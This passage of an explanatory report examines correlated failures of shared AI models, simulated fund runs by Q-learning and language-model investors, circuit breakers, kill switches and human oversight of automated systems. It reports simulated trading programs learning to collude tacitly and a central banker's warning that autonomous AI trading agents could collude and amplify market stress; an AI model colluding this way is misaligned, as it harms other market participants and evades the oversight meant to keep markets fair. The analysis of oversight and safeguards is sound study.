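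Two banks using the same model may get different answers because they write different prompts, supply different customer records and may train the model further on their own cases. *Picking on the Same Person* found that how developers adapt a shared model changes how much its failures coincide. Ali found no detectable tendency for separately drawn answers from one model to fail together on particular groups of questions. Such a tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Firms that copy one another's prompts may therefore lose some of the variety they would otherwise have.

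Changing the form of the task slightly reduces shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another. Using two different languages lowered these rates to 22 and 6 per cent.

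Researchers disagree about how similar AI models are in open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers even when a prompt has no single right answer, and that changes made when the models are used could not adequately fix this. In its best-known example, metaphors about time fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and did not find two clusters. They also objected to the original baseline of replies to unrelated prompts, because such replies are bound to differ more than replies to the same prompt. Some similarity remained against a stricter baseline, but changing how the models were prompted reliably increased variety. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the effect is real.

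Sharing a model also has advantages. A supplier that learns its model misreads a certain contract clause can correct it once for every customer, whereas forty banks with forty models would each have to discover the fault. But faulty updates travel by the same route as corrections, and they can spread quickly, as CrowdStrike's did.

Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. Hospitals might, for example, have to choose between sharing one model that misses a disease in 5 per cent of patients who have it and using separate models that each miss 8 per cent independently. The shared model would be better for patients who visit one hospital, but separate models would be much better for those who get a second opinion. Two separate models would both miss the disease in only 0.64 per cent of cases, while the shared model would repeat its mistakes and still miss 5 per cent. Whether monoculture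 is worth avoiding therefore depends on how often people rely on second opinions.

### From a shared error to shared harm

A benchmark puts the same question to every model at once and counts the wrong answers, but institutions rarely use models this way. Suppose forty banks use models that all misread one rare clause in a loan agreement. Their errors on that clause are perfectly correlated, but each bank encounters it in a different month, in an unrelated contract. The banks would face forty separate disputes, much as if forty clerks had each made a mistake.

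Shared errors cause damage all at once only if they happen at about the same time, as when every trading model misreads a news report in the same second or an update goes to every customer overnight. The decisions also have to be linked, through one market price, one applicant or one stock of medicine. For example, ten wrong refusals do more harm to one person who applied to ten lenders than to ten people who can each try nine others. Finally, the errors have to go uncaught until someone acts on them. If each of a hundred firms independently catches a given mistake nine times in ten, about ten will act on it, but all hundred may do so if they rely on a judge that makes the same mistake.

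None of the benchmark studies measures these conditions. The hiring records of Bommasani and colleagues come closest because they follow the same people through several real applications, but a recommendation may not lead to a rejection, and the harm falls on individuals one at a time. Correlations of 0.6 or 0.8 are therefore good evidence that a second model is a weaker safeguard than it looks, but they are little help in estimating the size of an accident.

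Insurers face the same gap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a change in a widely used model could affect every insured customer at once, but unlike a hurricane, it would involve no identifiable outside event and have no obvious measure of severity such as wind speed. The paper cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price losses that affect many customers at once.

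Updates are probably the most likely way for a dormant shared error to surface in several systems at once. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the Bank of England's advisory group on AI said that firms have limited control over their suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice, and identified this as a possible source of correlated risk. They also thought that firms using different underlying models could still fail together if their systems act quickly and depend on the same services.

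## Simulated markets with learning algorithms

The program that sold E-minis in the 2010 Flash Crash followed a rule that people had written. A program that learns its own rule might behave differently under stress, but real markets offer little evidence, because no official investigation appears to have traced a crash to modern machine learning. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, still described herding, and manipulation by self-learning algorithms, as possibilities (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

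Researchers build artificial markets, where they can run the same crisis many times and change one condition at a time. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is also using simulations to look for herding, in which many traders make the same move at once.

### Thirty investors and one fund

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, European Central Bank working paper, May 2026) simulates a mutual fund with 50 investors who each hold one share. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their share now for a payment of 1 or stay invested. The other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, so each payment of 1 uses up assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

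If W other investors redeem, one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments.

| Strength (θ) | Payoff from staying if nobody else redeems | Payoff if all 29 others redeem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Redeem |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Depends on the others |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

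Investors should always redeem when θ is below 0.5 and always stay when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, each investor has to guess what the others will do. At 0.6, for example, staying pays more only if fewer than 20 others redeem. Bank runs have the same structure, since people who would otherwise leave their money in a bank may withdraw it if they expect others to.

### Why the Q-learning investors kept redeeming

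A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the payoff it received.

In the simplest version of the experiment, Q-learning programs made the decisions for all 30 investors. After 500,000 rounds of training, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. This is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.56, they earned a little less than they would have if they had all stayed, but they never redeemed when staying was clearly better.

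The researchers then added the risk of default. θ became the probability that the fund doubles its money, and otherwise investors who stayed get nothing. The average return is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change behaviour. But the programs now tended to redeem together until θ reached about 0.85, well beyond the point where staying pays more on average whatever the others do. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, likens this to a bank run.

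They attribute it to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying then pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing when there is a default, an average of 1.6. Each new result counted for a tenth of the estimate, so every default lowers the estimated value of staying by 10 per cent. Five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that five given rounds all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, but training includes thousands of rounds at each level of θ. After such a streak, the program redeems and learns nothing more about staying unless it tries staying again at random.

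Nearly every choice is random at the start of training, but fewer than 1 in 100 are by the end. A program can therefore recover more easily from bad luck early in training than from bad luck later. At a θ of 0.8, the programs first learned to stay, which was correct, and only later drifted towards redeeming.

The failure is partly a common-cause failure, because a default lowers every remaining program's estimate at the same time, and partly a cascade, because each program that leaves reduces what the rest can earn. If all 29 others have left, staying at a θ of 0.8 still pays 1.05 on average, but a single default is then enough to push an accurate estimate below 1. When all 30 programs redeem, the 20 investors who never redeem also receive 37.5 per cent less than if everyone had stayed.

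### How the settings change the result

When Anand and colleagues varied the experiment, the size of the effect changed greatly. Programs that gave less weight to each new result took longer to switch from staying to redeeming, and the slowest learners still hardly redeemed at all when training ended. The researchers expect that those programs would also have redeemed with more training.

When investors got back 0.75 instead of nothing in a default, with the average return unchanged, the programs switched to staying at a θ about 20 percentage points lower and no longer redeemed where staying was clearly better. Excess redemption got worse in a version where the fund could run out of cash, even though investors who tried to redeem could then also end up with nothing. The programs in that version kept redeeming until θ was about 0.95.

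Another version had no default risk and gave each program its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. When the readings were imprecise, the programs redeemed more often than theory predicts, but some stayed, so there was no complete run. This suggests that differences in information, like differences between models, can protect a market. The protection was weak when there was default risk and the readings were precise, because the programs then redeemed at almost every level of θ.

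Constant experimentation would make the estimates more accurate, but Anand and colleagues reject it as unrealistic because training is costly. That is reasonable for a program that learns by trading real money. However, a firm can also let a program experiment cheaply on simulated prices, then freeze its rule before using it. How often real trading programs would wrongly abandon an action after bad results therefore depends on how firms train them.

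### Language models that could not agree

The researchers also gave the decision to DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They called the model separately for each of the 30 investors, using the same prompt and a temperature of zero to limit randomness. The model's decisions barely changed with default risk, because it compared average payoffs and had no record of past losses.

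In the middle range of θ, however, some calls produced a decision to redeem and others a decision to stay. A second language model classified the reasoning at a θ of 0.55. The decision was to stay when the reasoning predicted that other investors would stay, and to redeem when it predicted that others would play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or considered the worst case. Poor arithmetic didn't cause the disagreement. At a θ of 0.6, for instance, the calls correctly calculated that 20 redemptions by others would make the two choices equal.

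Thirty copies of one model with the same prompt disagreed, which complicates the usual worry about monoculture. Apparently, tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to change the model's decision. A partial run on a fund is less damaging than a complete one, but harder for the fund manager to plan for.

Giving each call its own imprecise reading of θ made the reasoning more uniform. In one round at 0.55, all 30 calls assumed that other investors would redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff. Because their own readings differed, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed. The overall pattern closely matched economic theory. Some calls identified the branch of game theory that the researchers were testing, so the model may have been drawing on economics papers in its training data. Anand and colleagues answer that simple recall would not have produced the disagreement in the version without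 private readings. They also tried a neutral prompt that did not mention a fund, but only in that version, so this test cannot rule out recall in the version with private readings, which matched theory most closely.

The neutral prompt led to fewer redemptions than the financial one, although the payoffs were the same. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes language models more cautious when a question is about money. If so, the wording of their prompts could make many firms more likely to sell at the same time.

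### Traders that learn to hold back

Other simulated traders have learned to coordinate to their own advantage. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied Q-learning programs that have private information about an asset's value and learn how aggressively to trade on it. If they all trade heavily, the price soon reflects that information and their profits shrink. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate.

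The programs arrived at this in two ways. When there was little random trading to obscure what others were doing, they learned to respond to signs of aggressive trading by trading aggressively themselves, which made it costly for any one of them to do so first. When prices were noisier, something like the hot stove effect was enough. If an aggressive order lost money by chance, the programs gave it a low estimate and stopped trying it. Anand and colleagues see a resemblance to their own result, except that the traders' mistake made them richer, while the fund investors' mistake made them poorer.

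Holding back in this way takes profits from other traders and makes prices less informative, but it is unlikely to cause a crash by itself. It matters for accidents mainly because programs can come to behave alike without a shared supplier or any link except the market price. Yang's 2024 simulation, which Anand and colleagues cite, is closer to a crisis because its two Q-learning programs could set off an attack on a currency.

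### Which of the simulated traders are agents

The Q-learning investors are non-agentic by the definition used here. They choose between two actions by looking up a number, and the version in *Ex Machina* updates that number using only the immediate payoff, so it does not take later rounds into account. The traders that Dou and his co-authors studied are harder to classify. They also use a learned rule to choose from a fixed menu, but they give weight to future profits, and punishing a rival at some cost to oneself looks much like pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues' stricter test would count against classifying either kind of program as non-agentic.

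The language-model investors are a doubtful example of a non-agentic system for a different reason. Each call receives one prompt and returns one word, with no tools, memory or control over what happens next, so it is a step in a fixed workflow. But the prompt instructs the model to maximise its return, and the model reasons about what others will do.

Hall's recent warning is about more autonomous systems. In *Principals and Agents*, a speech at a workshop on quantitative finance on November 11, 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*), he said that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willing buyers and sellers that a market needs (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when many agents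 respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The simulations make some of these dangers plausible even for much simpler programs.

### From the simulation to a market

The redemption experiment leaves out much of what stopped the flash crashes. It has one fund and no market price, so a wave of selling cannot create a bargain that attracts new buyers, as it did in 2010. No manager reviews the programs' decisions, no risk limit applies, and nobody can halt redemptions. These omissions make a complete run more likely than it would be in practice. Other simplifications make one less likely. Twenty of the 50 investors never leave, and in the main version the fund can always pay everyone who wants to redeem. The experiment also leaves out other funds, which in practice may own the same assets, so that one fund's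 forced sales reduce the value of another's holdings.

The payoffs are invented, and they affect what counts as a mistake. At a θ of 0.8, the fund has a one in five chance of losing everything. The benchmark for the programs is an investor who cares only about the average return, but a person investing her pension could sensibly prefer a guaranteed payoff of 1. Ordinary mutual funds rarely lose everything, and the programs behaved much better when a default cost investors only a quarter of their money. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about investments that usually pay well and occasionally collapse than about a typical share fund.

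It also assumes that programs make the final decision. In the 2026 survey of UK financial firms, 80 per cent of those that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500. A person who has to approve each sale adds slack, provided she checks the recommendations first.

The simulations cannot give the probability or the cost of a real crash. They show that programs with no goals beyond a payoff table can start a run on a fund that is sound on average, and they identify conditions under which this happens, such as rare total losses and little experimentation late in training. A regulator could check for those conditions only if it knew how firms had trained their programs. Anand and colleagues therefore want supervisors to collect information on training as well as on the types of AI in use. They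 have not yet tested what happens when Q-learning programs and language models invest in the same fund.

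## Evidence on circuit breakers, kill switches and slack

Nobody could halt redemptions from the simulated fund, but a real exchange can stop trading when prices fall too fast. It uses a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses a process when a measured quantity crosses a limit. A kill switch lets a person or monitoring program stop a system at once. Both create slack at the moment of failure, while other devices build it in beforehand.

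| Device | How it works | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Blocks trades outside a range around the recent price and pauses a share that stays at the edge | Also blocks buyers who would pay more |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all shares once an index has fallen by a set percentage | The index may be out of date |
| Pre-trade limit | Stops an oversized or badly priced order before it leaves the firm | Lets through many small wrong orders |
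| Kill switch | Cancels outstanding orders or disconnects a program | Cannot undo completed actions |
| Staged rollout with automatic rollback | Updates a few machines first and restores the old version if errors rise | Misses faults that produce no error message |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions per minute | Delays legitimate work at busy times |
| Manual fallback | Staff do the work by hand | Staff lose practice or are too few |
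| Spare supplier | Takes over when the usual one fails | May have the same faults |

Staged rollout works best against obvious failures. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and engineers would probably have noticed within minutes. Subtle failures take longer to detect. If a lender tries a new credit model on 100 applicants a day and it wrongly raises the refusal rate from 20 to 22 per cent, the lender would need about 3,200 applications, or a month, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. Automatic rollback works only if the old version is sound, which was not true at Knight Capital.

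### What the rules require

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to US exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous, before they reach the market. Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule.

EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. This stops further trading but leaves the firm with the positions from trades it has already made. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), gives more detailed, non-binding guidance on controls that act earlier in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing follows a review that regulators began after the flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, the year of Citigroup's mistaken basket order.

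ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who may override it, preferably by doing something deliberate such as entering the order again. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to avoid it by changing the limit or splitting the order, so a limit that the trading desk can lift by itself doesn't count as hard. Firms should also check the running total of the small orders that an algorithm sends, in case it gets stuck in a loop. Such a check could have stopped Knight's program early.

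If an outside supplier runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. It also warns that many small recalibrations of a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can intervene or halt them in a safe state. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that these duties have been postponed to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As ESMA notes, the Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so trading firms must still follow financial regulation's rules on stopping trading systems.

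### 1,278 halts in one day

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual securities. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes. The hardest test of these pauses came on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling as the US market opened.

*Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, is the official account of that day. Its main findings appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. At 9:30 a.m., SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent below its previous close. It was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

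Price bands triggered 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's) and 220 in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). The halts in exchange-traded products were concentrated in 327 products, about three each, while 80 per cent of such products had none.

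Part of the trouble came from another safeguard, the New York Stock Exchange's practice of opening shares partly by hand on volatile days so that staff could find a reasonable price. By 9:35 the exchange had opened shares in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but that morning they had no official opening price for many of those shares. The late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although those shares opened on time.

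The delayed openings also distorted the index used by the market-wide breaker, which stops all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, so for unopened shares it still used Friday's closing price. It showed a fall of 5.2 per cent when current trades implied about 8 per cent, so the breaker did not trigger. However, a halt might not have helped. One that began at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50, but SPY passed its opening price at 9:40.

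Reopening caused further difficulty because the exchange NYSE Arca limited how far the new price could be from the last one after a halt. Suppose a fund worth $38 has fallen to $28, and each reopening can raise the price by at most 5 per cent. The fund reopens at $29.40, which is too low for most owners to sell, and buyers soon push the price to the top of its permitted range, which triggers another halt. Getting back to $38 would take seven steps, or at least 35 minutes of halts.

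The SEC staff found that Arca's limits had slowed the rebound and may have caused more halts (Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*). Traders also told the SEC that the bands were twice as wide at the opening, so prices could fall in larger steps than they could later rise. But the traders credited the bands with preventing many clearly erroneous trades. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, also thought the halts had worked, but not the uncoordinated reopenings. Arca soon proposed temporary new limits based on the thresholds for cancelling erroneous trades (Federal Register, 2015).

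Three funds tracking the S&P 500 allow a closer comparison because they hold essentially the same shares. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), written by consultants, found that two of them followed S&P futures fairly closely and had gaps between buying and selling prices about six times as wide as usual. The third was halted twice, and between the halts its gap reached more than 250 times its average. Each halt also stopped trading in the fund's options, which investors might have used to protect themselves. The fund's price was clearly out of line with the shares it held, but the data do not show how much of this the halts caused, since a fund with few buyers is also more likely to be halted.

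### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits. It fell the remaining two percentage points within seven minutes after the first halt. On January 7 it reached both limits again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that day.

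*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts did not stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information. The two limits were also very close together. After the first halt, another 2 per cent fall would shut the market until the next morning, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to sell at once.

### How an approaching halt speeds up selling

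Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that it can arise even if every investor is calm and knows the rules. In the paper's model, two investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow, and the optimist borrows money from the pessimist to buy more shares.

Suppose the optimist has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. While the market is open, he can sell some as the price falls and keep his debt under control. If the market closes, he cannot sell, and a 50 per cent fall before it reopens would wipe him out. He must therefore repay his loan before the market closes, so he starts selling as the price nears the limit. At the limit, the pessimist has to be willing to hold the shares without borrowing, so the price depends entirely on the pessimist's view. The optimist's selling makes the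 price more volatile and the halt more likely.

Regulators who set the limit using data from years without a breaker will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trigger, and may set the limit too tight.

The 2017 model contains no panic or irrational trading, so a breaker can only do harm. A later version allows for irrational speculation. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can then make investors worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, which a halt prevents, or better off if they trade mainly to speculate irrationally, which a halt restrains.

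Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) also tested the magnet effect on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a breaker's limit, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). In the published paper, they describe the evidence as supporting the model's predictions. This is fair if it does not mean that the breaker caused all of the extra volatility, since a market near its limit has usually had bad news that day, which could produce much of the same pattern.

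Safeguards can also strengthen one another's magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move towards a limit as they near it. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares with their own upper price limits. By one measure, the magnet effect of those limits increased sixfold when the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide limit.

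Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, recommends setting wider limits for normally volatile markets, such as China's, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading. As a step in this direction, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models halts that depend on volatility instead of price, and finds that this reduces the side effects.

### The US halts of March 2020

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the US market-wide circuit breaker had triggered only once, in 1997. It then triggered four times in ten days, each time at the 7 per cent limit. The figures in the table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

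| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Index at close, compared with previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

Unlike in China, the index never reached the second limit, which is 13 per cent in the United States. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market "without causing harm". Its best evidence is that, soon after trading resumed, volatility fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. But, as with the 2010 pause, volatility might have fallen anyway. The group was also partly judging its members' own system, since it consisted of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms.

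Other assessments conflict. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought price falls seemed to accelerate towards the limit. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning and suggested it would probably have been fine without the halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices were still adjusting to overnight news, so there was little normal trading to compare with.

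The Working Group's records give better evidence on whether linked markets stopped together. More than 9,000 shares and funds halted on time. But CME, the futures exchange, did not receive the automatic signal, and about 4,400 contracts were traded before its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Overnight futures also could not fall more than 5 per cent, although the limit for shares was 7 per cent, so anyone who wanted to sell futures at a lower price had to wait for the share market to open. CME later raised its overnight limit to 7 per cent and arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares, so that share traders would have a current price.

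### People who oversee automated decisions

The CME staff acted within a minute because they were already on a conference call with the other exchanges and the rule specified when to stop. Most people who oversee an automated system must judge for themselves whether it is wrong, which is much harder.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The group was small, but every participant was qualified and had the image in front of them, and many reviewers of automated decisions lack one or both of those advantages.

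In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human overseers and argued from the available research that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also warned that a nominal overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable. The operator of Uber's test car was a nominal overseer.

Even an overseer who notices a fault may lack the authority or a reason to act, as in the Robodebt scheme. ESMA's briefing addresses this by requiring both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor a trading algorithm. The head of the trading desk does not count as independent, and neither does the IT department, which in ESMA's view lacks the power to challenge a trader. This is sensible, but independence alone does not help someone who cannot tell that an output is wrong.

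Overseers and manual fallbacks also need practice. US exchanges test their market-wide breaker four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test of reopening the day after a full closure, they found that their reopening plans differed. In March 2020, firms were unsure at first how to enter and cancel orders during a halt, and shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The Working Group listed experience and that day's more gradual fall in prices as possible reasons. A hospital or bank that has never switched off its AI system can expect similar confusion the first time it needs to, and by then the staff who did the work by hand may have left.

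### When stopping is dangerous

Halting a medical or electrical system can physically harm people, while halting share trading usually doesn't. If a hospital turns off a program that controls drug pumps, patients may miss doses. If a grid operator disconnects a program that balances supply and demand, a person or another system must take over within seconds. Even in markets, the 2016 sterling halts may have worsened the pound's fall because other traders' programs relied on the halted futures price.

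The AI Act's requirement of a safe state is therefore harder to meet than a requirement for an off switch, because designers have to decide beforehand what each system should do when it stops. A drug pump could continue at the last rate a nurse approved, and a grid controller could hand over to a simpler program with fixed rules. Two functions of the same organisation may also need different safe states. Stopping Robodebt's debt notices would have hurt no recipient, but stopping the welfare payments would have left people without money for food.

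### A payment pipeline

Suppose a company uses a language-model pipeline to approve suppliers' invoices. The model reads the supplier, amount and bank account from each invoice, and ordinary code then sends the payment. The pipeline makes ten payments a minute, averaging €2,000, for ten hours a day, 250 days a year. The figures in this example are invented.

To check the model, the company has a clerk read one randomly chosen invoice a minute, without seeing the model's answer, and type in the amount and account. Code then compares the clerk's entries with the model's. They normally disagree on 1 per cent of invoices, usually because of a harmless typing mistake. Counting approvals would reveal little, because a wrong payment also counts as an approval, and complaints from suppliers would arrive weeks late.

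The company looks at the clerk's results in batches of 20, so each batch takes 20 minutes. It wants to know how many disagreements in a batch should stop the pipeline. A false stop costs €3,000 in staff time and late fees. A severe fault makes 20 per cent of payments wrong, which amounts to €4,000 a minute. If the company eventually recovers three quarters of that money, each minute of delay costs it €1,000. A mild fault makes 5 per cent of payments wrong and costs €250 a minute. The table assumes one fault of each kind per year.

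| Disagreements needed to stop | False stops per year | Cost of false stops | Average loss, severe fault | Average loss, mild fault | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 | €379,000 | €21,000 | €19,000 | €419,000 |
| 3 | 7.5 | €23,000 | €25,000 | €66,000 | €114,000 |
| 4 | 0.3 | €1,000 | €34,000 | €314,000 | €349,000 |

A limit of three is cheapest. With a limit of two, false stops cost far more than the faults would, and staff will probably start ignoring alarms because they see a false one every other day. With a limit of four, false stops almost disappear, but a mild fault runs for an average of 21 working hours. If a false stop cost only €100, a limit of two would be cheapest.

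The company can save more by adding slack. If it holds every approved payment for one working day, it can cancel the waiting payments when the pipeline stops. With a limit of three, the severe fault would cost almost nothing and the mild one about €6,000 on average, so the yearly total would fall from €114,000 to about €29,000. Suppliers who normally wait 30 days for their money would hardly notice the extra day.

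The clerk sees only a tenth of the invoices and could easily miss one enormous mistake. Ordinary code should therefore block any payment above a fixed amount, any payment to a newly changed bank account, and all payments once the day's total passes a ceiling. As in ESMA's guidance for traders, the payments team should not be able to lift these blocks or avoid them by splitting an invoice.

Any member of the payments team should be able to stop the pipeline without giving a reason. The stop switch should withdraw the pipeline's permission to send money, so that the switch works even if the team cannot reach the model's supplier. Restarting the pipeline should require someone outside the team, such as a risk manager, whose performance targets do not depend on paying invoices quickly. That person would first run the pipeline on old invoices with known answers, then let it handle a small share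 of new ones. Meanwhile, clerks would pay urgent bills by hand, which they should practise every month.

A bank that offers instant transfers cannot hold payments for a day, so a severe fault would cost the full €1,000 a minute until somebody or something stopped it. The bank would need lower hard limits and faster automatic checks, and would have to accept more false stops.

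## How large an accident without an agent can become

A faulty invoice pipeline might cost its owner a few hundred thousand euros. Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, is more than ten million times higher. To get that far, an accident with no agent behind it would have to meet four conditions:

1. The system's output controls something that can kill or ruin very many people.
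2. The failure spreads, or strikes everywhere at once, faster than anyone stops it.
3. Nothing limits it before it reaches catastrophic size.
4. Nobody can undo the harm.

### Why an accident would need all four

Past accidents often stayed far below the threshold because they met only some of these conditions. CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers before anyone could react, but few of them controlled anything that could kill people. The 737 MAX software could kill people, but regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash. At Bhopal, the gas reached people before they could escape, but the plant held a finite amount. Most of the fall in prices during the 2010 Flash Crash reversed within half an hour.

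A slow failure can meet the second condition, but only if the people who could stop it act even more slowly, as they did for years with Robodebt. Asbestos has killed a very large number of people over many decades, although governments could have banned it at any time. Suppose hospitals use a dosing model for 500 million patients a year, and it kills one in 10,000 who would otherwise have lived. That is 50,000 deaths a year, so reaching 10 million would take 200 years. At one in 1,000, it would take 20 years, but hospitals would be more likely to notice.

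A failure can meet the third condition even if it has a limit. A nuclear war, for example, would end when the missiles ran out, but it would have become a catastrophe long before then. The fourth condition adds nothing once people have died, but it matters in the hours or weeks beforehand, when engineers may still restore a city's water or electricity. It also separates lasting financial losses from temporary ones, such as a fall in share prices that reverses within an hour.

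With these qualifications, it is hard to think of a catastrophe that lacks one of the four conditions, partly because they now come close to defining a catastrophe. They are more useful for finding the protection that a particular system still has. Even a system that meets all four might never cause a catastrophe, since something still has to trigger the failure.

### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear weapons meet the first and fourth conditions, because they can kill many millions of people and nobody can call back a missile in flight. A warning system without goals can contribute to a nuclear war simply by reporting a nonexistent attack to people who believe the report.

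In 1980, the US missile warning system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to track the missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, call this combination an important cross-check, because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects. When a signal was ambiguous, officers at four command posts conferred. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went to a second level, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the third, which would have included the president.

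Two of those four cases involved real objects, a rocket body falling out of orbit and a group of missiles that a Soviet submarine launched during training. The other two came from computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD).

On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed its data into NORAD's live warning displays. The screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), published by the archive, reports that ten fighters took off, along with the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The alarm ended because satellites and radars had detected no launches.

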